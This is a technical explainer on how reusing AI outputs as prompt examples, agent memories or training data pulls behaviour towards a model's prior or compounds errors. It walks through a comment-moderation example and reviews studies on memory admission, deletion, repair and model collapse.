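Real models usually do have leanings. Suppose the model's prior counts for as much as five examples, three of them "remove", and the prompt contains 15 real examples. If the model samples its answers, the expected share of removals is

f(p) = (3 + 15p) / 20 = 0.15 + 0.75p

The share of comments removed in each round is a linear function of the share in the previous round, and it converges to 0.15 / 0.25, or 60%, which is the model's prior. If the human moderators removed 10% of these comments, the share rises to 23%, 32% and 39% in the first three rounds and keeps climbing towards 60%, and if they removed 90%, it falls towards the same limit.

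Putting 45 examples in the prompt raises the gain to 0.9 but leaves the limit at 60%. More examples slow the return to the prior but don't prevent it. Whether the return does harm depends on the prior, since a model with good judgement would gradually correct a store full of bad labels.

### A majority of three examples

Saving only the winning answer can push the share towards an extreme. Suppose the model sees three randomly drawn examples and gives whichever answer is more common among them. It answers "remove" if all three examples say so, which has probability p³, or if exactly two do, which has probability 3p²(1 − p). Together these give

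f(p) = 3p² − 2p³

Over four rounds of reuse, a share of 60% rises to 65%, 72%, 80% and then 90%. By symmetry, a share of 40% falls to 35%, 28%, 20% and then 10%. The slope of the next round's share with respect to the current share p is 6p(1 − p), which is 1.5 at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%, so the two extremes are stable and 50% is a tipping point.

This rule can also remove errors from a store of examples. If 10% of the examples are wrong, the error rate falls to 2.8% after one round and 0.2% after two. But if 60% are wrong, nearly all the examples end up wrong after repeated rounds.

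Fresh human examples can hold the share near the middle. Let *h* be the share of each new store that comes from people, and suppose their decisions split evenly:

next p = (1 − h)(3p² − 2p³) + h/2

The slope at 50% is now 1.5(1 − *h*), which falls below 1 once *h* exceeds one third. When *h* is smaller than that, human examples make the split less extreme but don't prevent it.

| Human share of each new store | Where the share of "remove" settles |
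|---|---|
| None | 0% or 100% |
| 10% | 6% or 94% |
| 20% | 15% or 85% |
| 30% | 31% or 69% |
| More than one third | 50% |

The one-third threshold depends on the rule the model follows. If the model followed the majority of 15 examples, the slope at 50% would be about 3.1 and the threshold about 68%. The result also depends on people being evenly split. Under the original rule, if people remove 30% of these comments and supply 40% of each new store, the share of "remove" in the store settles at about 16%, because following the majority keeps reducing the minority answer's share. Human examples can therefore prevent a runaway without bringing the store to the human rate.

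### Growing a store or replacing it

Most example stores keep their old entries. If a store of *N* entries gains *m* new ones, its share becomes

new share = p + (m / (N + m)) × (f(p) − p)

The last bracket is zero exactly when f(p) = p, so a growing store has the same fixed points as one that the site replaces, but it moves towards them in smaller steps. Under the majority rule, one round takes a replaced store from 60% to 65%, and a store of 1,000 that gains 100 answers from 60% to only 60.4%.

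The steps also get smaller as the store grows. In the straight-line case, the remaining distance to the limit is proportional to N^−(1−g), where N is the size of the store and g is the gain. With a gain of 0.8, a store of 1,000 answers that is fully replaced each round halves the distance in about three rounds, or 3,000 new answers. A growing store has to grow to 32 times its original size, which takes 31,000 new answers. With a gain of 0.9, it has to grow to 1,024 times its original size.

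Proportional copying is an exception, since the behaviour's share can settle at any level in a growing store but ends at 0% or 100% in one that is replaced. The delay is also shorter than it looks for narrow topics, because ten relevant entries can quickly become 320 when readers argue about a news event. A system that favours recent entries in retrieval also behaves more like one that replaces its store.

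### Iterated learning

Cognitive scientists study similar loops, which they call iterated learning. Each learner in a chain infers a rule from data that the previous learner produced, then produces data for the next. The original aim was to explain why human languages share certain features. *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) analyses the case where every learner reasons by Bayes' rule from the same prior.

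The result depends on how learners choose among rules. If they sample a rule according to its probability given the data, the chain converges to the prior whatever the first learner saw, because the prior acts on every learner and the first data enter the chain only once. The amount of data each learner sees affects how fast the chain converges, but not what it converges to. The proof requires that the chain can move between rules. If each rule produced data that no other rule could produce, learners would keep passing on the first rule.

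The arithmetic for two languages also works for two moderation policies. Suppose the policies differ only on comments with mild swearing, which make up half of all comments. The strict policy removes them and the lenient one keeps them. Each learner sees one decision, adopts a policy and makes one decision for the next learner, with a 5% chance of a slip. All learners give the strict policy a prior of 60%. The table shows the probability that a learner adopts the strict policy when the first learner is lenient.

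| Learner | Samples a policy | Picks the likelier policy |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0% | 0% |
| Second | 36% | 53% |
| Third | 50% | 76% |
| Fourth | 56% | 87% |
| Long run | 60% | 95% |

The 60% describes many chains at once. A single chain keeps switching between the two policies and is strict about 60% of the time.

Learners who pick the likelier policy exaggerate the prior because half the decisions they see carry no information. After seeing a comment without swearing, a learner who samples still chooses the lenient policy 40% of the time, but a learner who picks the likelier policy never does. Among learners who pick the likelier policy, the lenient one persists only through informative examples and slips. In this example, the long-run figure is 95% for any prior above 50% and below 95%, so a slight preference has the same effect as a strong one. *Culture and biology in the origins of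 linguistic structure* (Kirby, 2017) describes the same pattern in a model of word forms, where the existence of a bias mattered but its strength did not.

The exaggeration can be much larger when there are many possible rules. In *Innateness and Culture in the Evolution of Language*, Dowman, Kirby and Griffiths modelled miniature languages with four meanings, each belonging to one of four classes. Only 4 of the 256 possible languages put every meaning in the same class. Learners slightly preferred these regular languages, giving the four a combined prior probability of about 2.3%. When learners picked the likeliest language after seeing ten examples, the four made up 58% of the languages in the long run. With three examples they made up 84%, because learners with less evidence rely more on the prior.

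Chains of people can also lose their starting data quickly. *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning* (Chazelle and Wang, 2016) describes an experiment in which the first person saw 20 points scattered around a falling line and redrew them from memory for the next person. After nine rounds, the points followed a rising line.

Chazelle and Wang also proved that a chain can preserve the original rule if the amount of data grows slowly. For a fixed set of possible rules, logarithmic growth in the number of examples from one learner to the next is enough. With the two moderation policies, their formula gives 38 examples for the first learner, 57 for the tenth and 76 for the hundredth. Every later learner then has at least a 95% chance of adopting the original lenient policy, though the chain may need fewer examples than this. The calculation also assumes that learners weigh the evidence correctly,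 and the findings on copying and position effects give reason to doubt that language models do.

### Coin flips with GPT-4 and later models

In *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) ran such chains with GPT-4. In one task, the prompt gave the results of ten coin flips and asked how many heads to expect in another 100. A random sampler then used the answer as the coin's probability of heads and drew ten new flips for the next prompt. They ran 100 chains for 12 rounds, starting with coins that had a 30%, 50% or 70% chance of heads. The estimated probabilities moved towards 0 or 1 over the rounds, forming a U-shaped distribution. Zhu and Griffiths took this distribution to be GPT-4's prior about coins, and it resembled results from people.

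GPT-4 supplied only the estimate, and the random sampler generated each round's flips. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (Cui and Yu, 2025) shows that the sampler could produce the same pattern by itself. If a model that sees seven heads in ten always predicts 70 in 100, this is proportional copying with ten replaced entries. Every chain then ends at all heads or all tails, even though the model has no prior favouring biased coins. The effect is visible within twelve rounds. If p is the proportion of heads, p(1 − p) is largest for an even mix and zero at the extremes. Each draw of ten flips lowers its average by a tenth, so 28% of it remains after 12 draws.

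The two explanations differ on how the starting point affects the outcome. If a chain samples from a prior, the effect of its starting point fades, whereas under proportional copying the chance of ending with all heads equals the starting share of heads. Cui and Yu therefore varied the first result from zero to ten heads and ran the task with six models, which did not include the original GPT-4.

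| Model | Where the estimates settled | Did the start matter? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0 or 1 | yes, as in proportional copying |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku | around 0.5 | no |
| Llama 3.1 70B | mostly low values | no |
| GPT-4o | 1 | no |

GPT-4o almost never predicted zero heads, so its chains could leave 0 but not 1, and they all ended at 1. The sixth model, the small Gemma 2 2B, avoided predicting all heads instead. In an otherwise neutral loop, a bias that appears only at one extreme can determine where every chain ends. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and they differ so much from one another that their results are a poor guide to newer models.

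The models behaved more alike when they had relevant knowledge. In another task from Zhu and Griffiths, the prompt gave a man's current age and asked how long he would live, and the sampler drew the next age at random between 1 and that prediction. All six of Cui and Yu's models converged to similar distributions regardless of the starting value. This is the benign form of a return to the prior, because repeated reuse removed the effect of a bad starting value.

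### When the model writes the next examples

In *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*, Ren, Guo and colleagues asked a language model to invent acronyms and the words they stand for, giving it its own earlier outputs as prompt examples. Language models tend to prefer common words, so the researchers tracked how many acronyms were themselves common words, such as "loop". They started with 20 acronyms and had the model write 20 more in each round. In one version, the prompt examples came only from the previous round, and in another, they were drawn at random from a pool that kept every round's output.

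| Common words among the first 20 | Final share, last round's examples | Final share, examples from the whole pool |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (10%) | 44% | 91% |
| 4 (20%) | 94% | 60% |
| 6 (30%) | 93% | 96% |
| 8 (40%) | 98% | 89% |
| 10 (50%) | 96% | 83% |

The share rose in all ten cases, as a pull towards the prior would predict. Keeping the old outputs did not prevent the rise. The final share was lower with the whole pool in three of the five comparisons, but the results varied too irregularly to show a reliable difference. When the researchers allowed only unusual acronyms as examples, the final share stayed between 22% and 50%.

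Ren and colleagues also tested chains in which the model had to state its rule. The model saw which combinations of objects switched on a light, worked out what each object did, and used that rule to write new examples for the next round. The researchers created a bias by calling one object "screen" and adding an instruction to turn off the screen after the experiment. The rule that the screen left the light off became more probable over the rounds, and this happened more easily when the examples gave weak evidence. In a further test with four models, the final rules correctly explained an average of only 4.8 to 6.4 of the original eight examples. Checking each new rule against those eight examples limited the drift, raising the average to between 6.5 and 7.7.

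Different behaviours can drift at different rates in the same loop. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) passed texts along chains of language models and found that toxicity converged more strongly on particular levels than length did. A site that measures the gain for removals can't assume the same figure applies to the wording of its explanations.

A single curve may not be enough even for one property. If f has a positive slope throughout, repeated reuse can move a share up or down but can't reverse its direction. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, found a reversal when they trained two models with 7 billion weights on model-written text for ten generations. They restarted from the same original model each time, so every generation had the same prior. They scored how consistently sentences with similar meanings had similar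 structures, with higher scores meaning more consistency. The score rose to 0.47 by the third generation and then fell to 0.31 by the tenth, so measuring only the first three generations would have missed the decline. The score also rose and fell when the first texts were artificially regular, which counts against the early rise having come only from tidying up messy human writing.

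## Deciding what to store, keep and delete

The calculations in the previous section assumed that every new answer enters the store. An operator can choose to store only some answers, and can also delete answers later. Most of the evidence on these choices comes from AI agents, systems in which a language model carries out a task in several steps, for example by running code or searching a website. Many agents use a form of write-back in which the stored item is longer than a typical answer. They save a record of each run, containing the task and what the agent did, and retrieve similar records as examples for later tasks.

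### Four rules for adding records

In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested three agents that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. One wrote code to answer questions about patients' health records, one planned a car's path over the next few seconds, and one identified types of attack in network traffic. The agents retrieved four, one and three past records per task, respectively. Each started with 100 or 180 such records and worked through 1,200 to 2,392 tasks.

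The researchers compared four rules for adding records. The fixed store never grew, and the store-everything rule saved every run, good or bad. The weak filter used a language model to judge whether each run was good enough to save. The strict filter compared each result with the known right answer, as a stand-in for a careful human reviewer. The table shows how often each agent succeeded.

| Rule | Health-record queries | Driving | Network attacks |
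|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed store | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Store everything | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Weak filter | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Strict filter | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

When the first two agents stored everything, each accumulated more than 2,000 records but performed worse than with its original 100 or 180. The strict filter gave the best results for all three agents, with 42% to 66% as many records as storing everything.

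The weak filter had mixed results. It nearly doubled success on health-record queries, although it only checked whether the model considered the task finished. Runs that never reached that point were probably almost all failures, so even this crude test removed many bad examples. For driving, a language model judged whether the planned path looked sensible, though a sensible-looking path can still be far from the right one. The driving agent did worse with this filter than with a fixed store.

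### How errors spread through the store

Xiong and colleagues also measured how closely each task matched the retrieved records, and how closely the agent's output matched the stored output. As the stores grew, retrieval found closer matches and the outputs became more like the stored ones. The researchers call this experience-following, and it resembles the copying effect in labelling. In the driving task, it also appeared with the larger models GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. But similar tasks often have similar right answers, so some of the similarity between outputs would exist without copying.

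A replay of the driving task gives better evidence. For each task, the researchers used the same retrieved records as before but replaced the agent's stored path with the correct one. Since only the stored paths differed, any difference in success had to come from errors in them.

Under every rule that added records, the agent at first did worse with its own stored answers than with the correct ones. With the store-everything rule and the weak filter, this gap widened as the agent worked through more tasks. A flawed path influences a new one, which then enters the store and influences others. Xiong and colleagues call this error propagation. The gap could also widen even if the error rate didn't rise, because a larger store supplies closer matches, and agents copy close matches more faithfully. The replay measures the combined damage from both.

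With correct answers, the store that kept everything performed about as well as the weakly filtered one despite being nearly twice the size, so the extra records did little harm or good.

Under the strict filter, the gap closed, and after about 2,000 tasks the agent did slightly better with its own successful paths than with the correct ones, perhaps because a model can more easily imitate an answer it could have written.

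### Agents that improve from their own successes

An agent can therefore improve a lot by reusing its own outputs if a reliable check separates the good ones from the bad. *Self-Generated In-Context Examples Improve LLM Agents for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Sarukkai, Xie and Fatahalian, 2025) tested this with GPT-4o-mini on household chores in a text-based simulation, database queries, and a game of combining elements to make new ones. Each store of examples started with 4 to 18 supplied by humans. The agent practised on training tasks, and the software saved only the runs that the task environment scored as successful.

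| Examples in the store | Household chores | Database queries | Combining elements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human examples only | 73% | 75% | 55% |
| All successful runs added | 89% | 79% | 64% |
| Most useful successful run for each task | 90% | 81% | 72% |
| Most useful runs, plus copying of the best stores | 93% | 82% | 69% |

For household chores, adding successful runs helped about as much as switching to the larger GPT-4o, which scored 88% with only human examples. Most of the gains came from the first quarter of the training tasks.

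Some successful runs were bad examples. An agent can make a poor decision and still finish the task, and a later agent that copies the decision may be less lucky. Sarukkai and colleagues therefore scored each record by what happened when agents used it:

Q = Σ oᵢfᵢ / Σ fᵢ

Here oᵢ is 1 if task *i* succeeded and 0 if it failed, and fᵢ is the number of times the agent retrieved the record during that task. If an agent retrieves a record four times in a successful task and once in a failed one, the record scores 0.8. For each training task, the software kept only the successful run with the highest score. This raised success in the element game from 64% to 72%. However, a good record can score badly if it mainly matches difficult tasks.

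Five stores grown from the same tasks also ended up with noticeably different success rates. An early record guides many later runs, so small initial differences can spread through a whole store, much as the first few draws from a Pólya urn shape its later contents. The researchers tried growing five stores in parallel and regularly replacing the worst with a copy of the best. By itself, this raised the success rate on household chores from 89% to 91% but didn't help with the other tasks. It also required five times as many model calls during training.

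Agents can also store general lessons instead of complete runs. *ARCMEMO* (Ho, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested this on puzzles from ARC-AGI, a benchmark in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must work out the rule that turns one into the other. A memory of general lessons raised the score of OpenAI's o4-mini on 100 puzzles from 55.2 to 59.3. But the lessons came from 160 solutions written by people, and the memory didn't change during the test, so the gain is little evidence of what happens when a model's own outputs are reused.

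In a separate test, Ho and colleagues added ideas from the model's own solutions to its memory after every ten puzzles. Compared with a fixed memory, this lowered the score by 0.7 points when the model had no retries and raised it by 2.3 points when it had two. Both differences are small compared with the variation between runs. Software can test a proposed rule on a puzzle's example grids before saving anything, which is a great advantage for this kind of reuse. Ho and colleagues consider some such feedback necessary, because ideas from wrong solutions would carry the mistakes forward.

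Where no automatic check exists, feedback can be used instead. In Gallego's *Distilling Feedback into Memory-as-a-Tool* (2026), one model wrote texts, and a second judged them against a scoring guide that the first couldn't see. The first model turned the comments into general advice, saved it in files and read them before later tasks. On a sequence of 12 mixed tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.78 with this memory and 0.52 without it. In another test with three models, two rounds of feedback were enough to match a method that critiqued and rewrote every answer. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the memory also cost much less than rewriting.

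These samples are small, and a model judge supplied both the feedback and the scores. The writers clearly learned to produce work that the judge scores highly. That is the right goal if the scoring guide defines good work, but if the judge's feedback and scores had favored a bad habit, the writers would have learned it just as well and scored higher for it.

### Choosing an admission test

An admission test decides which answers may enter the store. Comment moderation has no automatic check, so the site may instead test whether a new answer agrees with those already stored. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can go badly wrong.

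One experiment gave a model a store of ten records about an invented company, nine with the same wrong figure and one with the right figure. At each of 150 steps, the software drew eight records at random, asked the model for the figure and saved its answer to the store. Most stores ended either almost entirely wrong or mostly right. In two runs with Google's Gemma 3, seven of the first eight records drawn were wrong. In one run, the model still gave the right figure at the first step, and 7% of the final store was wrong. In the other, it gave the wrong figure at that step, and 99% of the final store was wrong.

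The researchers then added a gate that admitted answers only if they agreed with the majority in the store. When the store was mostly right at the start, the gate helped or made no difference. When it was mostly wrong, the gate rejected the corrections, and the stores of all five models ended up about 99% wrong. The gate tests only for consistency with the store, so it protects the majority whether it is right or wrong.

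Checking even a few answers can help, especially early on. Chen and colleagues added 15 correct records to the mostly wrong store at different times and counted how often the store still ended up mostly wrong.

| When the correct records arrived | Stores that ended mostly wrong |
|---|---|
| At the start | 20% |
| Evenly spread | 33% |
| At the end | 40% |
| Never | 47% |

Each percentage comes from only 15 runs. In a larger test with 220 runs, 79% of stores with no added correct records ended up mostly wrong. The exact figures are therefore unreliable, but the order stayed the same. One reason is that each addition matters more while the store is small. A correct record lowers the wrong share by 9% when the store has 10 records and by less than 1% when it has 150. An early record can also influence every later answer.

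For the moderation site, this suggests having people review the first few decisions about each new topic instead of spreading the same number of reviews evenly over the year. How much this helps will depend on how the site retrieves examples. When Chen and colleagues replaced random draws with similarity search, the share of stores that ended up mostly wrong changed by 50 percentage points in one setting.

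Labelling records with their source made no difference in this experiment unless the label was related to whether the answer was correct. If model-made answers are right as often as the others, a reader has no reason to discount an answer labelled "model-made". The label "checked by a person who hadn't seen the suggestion" is more informative because it gives a reason to trust the answer.

An admission test can combine several kinds of evidence. *Adaptive Memory Admission Control for LLM Agents* (2026) presents a system that combines simple rules with a single model judgement of how useful an item will be. The type of content was the most influential factor. A moderation site could similarly admit obvious spam decisions automatically and require human review of decisions about swearing, where it knows the model is biased.

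A filter that rejects the model's wrong answers fills the store with cases the model already handles well and leaves out the cases where it most needs examples. So when a moderator overturns a decision, the site should save the comment with the corrected answer.

### Keeping runs or keeping rules

A store can keep the original records, summaries of them, or both. A rule such as "keep mild swearing" takes up less space than 20 past decisions and is easier to apply to an unfamiliar comment. But as Gou notes, summarizing many items can lose details and conditions. For example, "remove comments that call someone a bloody idiot" might become "remove comments that contain 'bloody'".

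A faulty rule may also be harder to remove than a faulty record, because the decisions it influenced remain in memory after the rule is deleted. Suppose the moderation agent retrieves the rule about "bloody" and removes "This bloody printer has jammed", and write-back saves that decision. A moderator then notices the rule and deletes it. The next time the agent summarises its past decisions, it finds several removals of comments that contain "bloody" and infers the same rule again. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) calls this error reproduction.

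One proposal is to keep the runs and their outcomes but not rules drawn from them. For each new task, the agent retrieves past runs and can write guidance from them, which the software discards after the task. A selector uses results on similar tasks to choose whether the guidance should list useful actions from successful runs, give an overall plan, or warn about past failures. It can also show the agent the runs without any guidance.

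Wang and colleagues compared this design with three others on household chores, online shopping and school science, using three open models. Each agent practiced for ten rounds of 50 tasks, and the researchers then tested it on separate tasks with its memory fixed. These are the average success rates over the nine combinations of model and task type.

| What the agent kept | Average success |
|---|---|
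| Runs, with temporary guidance discarded after use | 59.9% |
| Runs only | 53.5% |
| Rules only | 49.0% |
| Runs and rules | 49.3% |

Adding rules to the runs lowered average success by about 4 points. The first design's advantage can't come entirely from discarding its guidance, since it also has a selector that adapts to the task. A more direct comparison used temporary guidance in both versions and changed only whether the software also stored it for later tasks.

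| Model and tasks | Guidance discarded | Guidance stored |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout, household chores | 54.7% | 26.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout, shopping | 46.3% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, household chores | 96.0% | 92.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, shopping | 54.0% | 47.3% |

Storing the guidance lowered success in all four cases. For Llama 4 Scout on household chores, success was slightly below the 29.3% it achieved with no memory. The comparison is good evidence that storing guidance did harm in these systems, but it doesn't show how. Old guidance might have taken up room in the prompt or applied badly to new tasks without causing the agent to infer the same error again.

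The evidence for error reproduction is only correlational. Wang and colleagues flagged a stored rule if tasks that retrieved it had a success rate at least 5 percentage points lower than tasks that didn't. In most of the six settings, new rules that agents wrote from past runs were more likely to be flagged if a flagged rule had been in the prompt during at least one of those runs. The largest difference was 55 percentage points.

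This pattern could arise without any error passing from rule to rule. Suppose a good rule about heating food applies mainly to difficult tasks. It will be flagged because those tasks often fail, and the next rule about heating food may be flagged for the same reason. The researchers didn't control for difficulty, and they had no group sizes or reliable margins of error for these figures. A stronger test would be to plant a known error in a rule, delete the rule and check whether the error came back.

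Stored rules can help when they are correct. In a small test on 30 tasks that involved using apps, Qwen3-Coder-Next succeeded on 23% without rules, 40% with correct rules and 20% with incorrect ones. The difference between incorrect rules and none is about one task.

Checking rules before storing them had mixed effects in a shopping test where OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reviewed new rules. Success with the rules-only design rose from 38.7% to 46.0%, but success fell from 56.0% to 44.0% when the researchers added the approved rules to the design with temporary guidance. Gallego and Ho et al. both reported gains from stored lessons, but those lessons drew on a judge's feedback or human-written solutions. The moderation site would do best to keep its original decisions as the permanent record and store a rule only after a person has compared it with the cases it is meant to summarise.

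### Rules for deleting records

Admission tests make mistakes, and the site's policy may change after a record enters the store. Xiong and colleagues tested two ways of removing records. One deleted records that the agent had retrieved at most once, or not at all, over a period of 200 or 300 tasks. The other deleted a record if an agent had used it several times and the average score of those runs was too low. In the table, "strict" and "weak" refer to the evaluator that decided which records to add. In the last row of each group, the same evaluator also scored the runs for deletion.

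| Evaluator and deletion rule | Health-record queries | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict, no deletion | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |
| Strict, delete if rarely used | 39.0% | 50.9% | 61.8% |
| Strict, delete if results are poor | 42.7% | 51.8% | 67.7% |
| Weak, no deletion | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Weak, delete if rarely used | 30.3% | 36.4% | 59.6% |
| Weak, delete if results are poor | 32.0% | 34.0% | 53.1% |

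Deleting rarely used records made the stores 60% to 85% smaller and never lowered success by more than 1.5 points. A moderation site should still be careful about doing this, because a human decision about an unusual kind of threat may go unused for a year and then be the only good precedent.

Deletion based on results helped all three agents when the evaluator was strict. With the weak evaluator, it lowered success by 3.0 points on driving and 7.6 on network attacks. In the network test, the weak evaluator probably removed useful records and kept bad ones. A shortage of records wasn't the cause, because the store ended up slightly larger than without deletion.

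Suppose, for example, that the evaluator is a language model biased against mild swearing, and the software deletes any record whose average score is below 0.5 after five uses. A human "keep" decision leads to five correct "keep" answers, but the evaluator approves only one, so the record averages 0.2 and the software deletes it. A model-made "remove" decision leads to five wrong removals, and the evaluator approves them all, so that record stays, with a perfect score. The rule gradually removes the human decisions that could have corrected the model, leaving records that reflect the evaluator's bias.

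Using the same weak evaluator to decide what to store and what to delete makes this worse, because neither step can catch the other's mistakes. Before letting a model delete anything, the site should compare the model's scores with independent human judgements, especially on the comments where the site suspects a bias.

A record can be a poor example even if its answer is right. Xiong and colleagues found that strict, results-based deletion removed records that had matched new tasks about as well as the records it kept. But when the agent had used the removed records as examples, its outputs had been much less like the stored ones. They call this misaligned experience replay. In moderation, a stored comment such as "Calling people idiots is against the rules here" would be a misaligned example when the new comment is a real insult. The site could stop using that record as an example but keep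 it in its history of decisions.

### Repairing what a bad record influenced

Deleting a bad record does not remove the answers and summaries it has already influenced. *AfterDeleteBench* (2026) compares two ways of deleting from agents' memories. The first deletes only the original record and leaves earlier summaries unchanged. The second also uses recorded sources to find all the summaries that drew on the record, then retires those summaries and rebuilds them from the remaining sources. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, points out that systems which compress their memories into summaries may already have destroyed the record of sources that the second method needs. A site should therefore save the identifiers of the source decisions with every summary, as well as every answer.

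*MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a full repair procedure. The system immediately withdraws a bad record and everything derived from it, so that no agent can use them during the repair. It then tries to rebuild the derived items from valid sources and checks the new versions. An item returns to use only if it and the repaired items it depends on have all passed the check.

Suppose the site finds that decision A wrongly removed a comment. A served as an example for decision B, and summary S draws on B and on a human decision, H. The site withdraws A, B and S but keeps using H. It corrects A, decides B again, and then rewrites S from the new B and H. If nobody can settle B, any version of S that draws on B has to stay out of use.

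Repairs cost time and money, so the system also has to choose which ones to make. Zhao and colleagues choose the set of items *i* that maximises

Σ (wᵢ − λcᵢ)

where wᵢ is an item's value, cᵢ is the cost of repairing it, and λ sets how heavily cost counts. The set must include everything that its members depend on. With λ at 0.3, suppose B has a value of 1 and a cost of 4, which gives −0.2, and S has a value of 3 and a cost of 2, which gives 2.4. B isn't worth repairing for its own sake, but S needs it, and the two together score 2.2, so the system repairs both.

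After a deletion, a correction or a change to the agent's tools, six existing memory systems left between 69.8% and 94.3% of the affected items in use. With the repair procedure, none remained in use. This follows from the design, because the system withdraws every item on its list and the test assumed that the list was complete.

Correcting a wrong answer usually preserves more of the store than deleting it, because the system can rebuild derived items from the replacement. In one benchmark, 45.1% of the derived items marked for repair returned to use after corrections, compared with 22.4% after deletions. In the other, the figures were 33.1% and 5.1%.

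Applying this procedure to every prompt example could mean withdrawing a very large number of decisions. If a bad record has appeared in 20 prompts, and each of the resulting decisions has appeared in 20 more, up to 420 decisions descend from it. Many will be right, because the bad record was only one of several examples and may not have affected the output. The site could withdraw them all temporarily and run each case again without the bad record or its descendants. Decisions that stay the same could return to use after a person has checked a sample, and people could review the ones that change.

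Tracing descendants also misses mistakes that have the same cause but no common ancestor. If the model removed "Damn this weather" because of its own bias against swearing, it probably also removed similar comments when that decision wasn't in the prompt. Because no record links these mistakes, the site has to search the store for other comments with mild swearing and have people check those decisions, whichever examples were in the prompts.

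## Training a model on its own outputs

Correcting stored examples doesn't change a model that has already trained on them. If that model generates the answers for the next round of training, its tendencies can pass to later versions. Rare content can disappear by chance, and existing tendencies can grow stronger. A safeguard against one of these problems may do little to prevent the other.

### Why rare content disappears

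Suppose the moderation site needs practice comments for training and starts with 100 that its readers wrote, two of them veiled threats. A model learns the proportions exactly and writes 100 new comments at random. The probability that none of them is a veiled threat is 0.98^100, or about 13%. The next model trains only on the new comments, so if they contain no veiled threats, neither it nor any later model will write one. The table shows the probability that a kind of comment has vanished after repeated rounds.

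| Share of the original 100 comments | After 1 round | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | under 0.1% | 4% | 16% |
| 5% | 0.6% | 20% | 41% |
| 2% | 13% | 53% | 70% |
| 1% | 37% | 73% | 84% |

This is genetic drift again, and it can remove the many rare things in real text. If 20 kinds of comment each start at 1%, only about three will remain after ten rounds. Larger samples slow the loss, but a larger collection also contains rarer things.

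The sampling method can speed up the loss of rarer outputs. A setting called temperature controls how strongly sampling favours the most probable options. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities before rescaling them, which turns a choice between 2% and 98% into one between 0.04% and 99.96%. Deterministic generation always takes the most probable option, so the rarer one disappears at once.

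Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues made the problem widely known with *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They proved that, for simple statistical models, training each model only on the previous one's samples eventually leads to collapse, and they showed similar damage in a small language model. In an earlier version of the work, mixing a small fraction of the original data into each round slowed the decline but didn't stop it.

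### Replacing data or adding to it

In that proof, each round's outputs replace the older data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when the outputs are added to the human data instead. For linear regression, they proved that the expected error stays below a fixed limit, however many rounds follow. If the outputs replace the old data, the error grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

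To see why, suppose a model only has to learn the average length of readers' comments. It makes its first estimate from 100 human comments. Let the expected squared error of that estimate be 1. In each later round, the model writes 100 comments whose lengths vary around its current estimate as much as real ones do, then estimates the average again. If each new batch replaces the last, every round adds another 1 to the error. If the batches accumulate, the tenth makes up only a tenth of the data, so its random error moves the average a tenth as far and adds only 1/100. The total error is then 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. The same factor appears in the limit on the error for linear regression.

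| Batches of 100 comments | All human | Each batch replaces the last | Batches accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 10 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 100 | 1.63 |

Accumulating data keeps the error from growing without limit, but the model's comments add no new information about readers. Ten batches of human comments would have reduced the error to 0.1.

Some papers on model collapse appear to conflict partly because they define collapse differently. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) defines it as a decline in performance as more synthetic data enters training, and notes that even a small proportion can cause it. Gerstgrasser and colleagues count it as collapse only if the error grows without limit. An error that rises from 1 to 1.55 and then levels off meets only the review's definition.

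Accumulation works less well against errors that are always in the same direction. Suppose a model always writes comments 5% longer than those it trained on. If each batch replaces the last, the tenth model will train on comments that are 55% too long. If the batches accumulate, its training comments will average 10% too long, and the excess will keep growing, but more and more slowly. Gerstgrasser and colleagues sampled all their synthetic data at random and left deterministic generation to future work.

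### Guarantees when human data keeps arriving

Most sites also receive some new human data. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) lists proofs that mixing in clean data limits collapse for linear models, kernel methods, softmax classifiers and several other kinds of learner. *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (Wang, Niu and Li, February 2026) gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on one type of model.

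In their setting, each round adds fresh human data and new model outputs to everything collected so far, and a model trains on the whole collection without knowing which is which. Let α be the human share of each new batch. Let *p* describe how fast the learner improves on clean data, so that its error falls in proportion to n^−p with *n* samples. After *t* rounds, apart from a logarithmic factor when *p* and α are equal,

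error ≤ C × t^−min(p, α)

where C is a constant. The error therefore tends to zero for any human share above zero, but it may do so very slowly. If *p* is 0.5 and the human share is 60%, halving this bound takes four times as many rounds. With a human share of 10%, it takes 1,024 times as many. This is the same slow approach as in a growing store with a gain of 0.9. If a model copies its training data faithfully, only the 10% of fresh human data pulls the collection back towards the truth.

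The guarantee requires that the human share of the data stay fixed and that the human data be a random sample of what the model should learn. A moderation site that sends only doubtful comments to its moderators doesn't meet the second condition. Wang, Niu and Li show that if the human data has a constant bias, training converges to the biased distribution. If the bias shrinks over time, the error can still reach zero, but no faster than the bias does.

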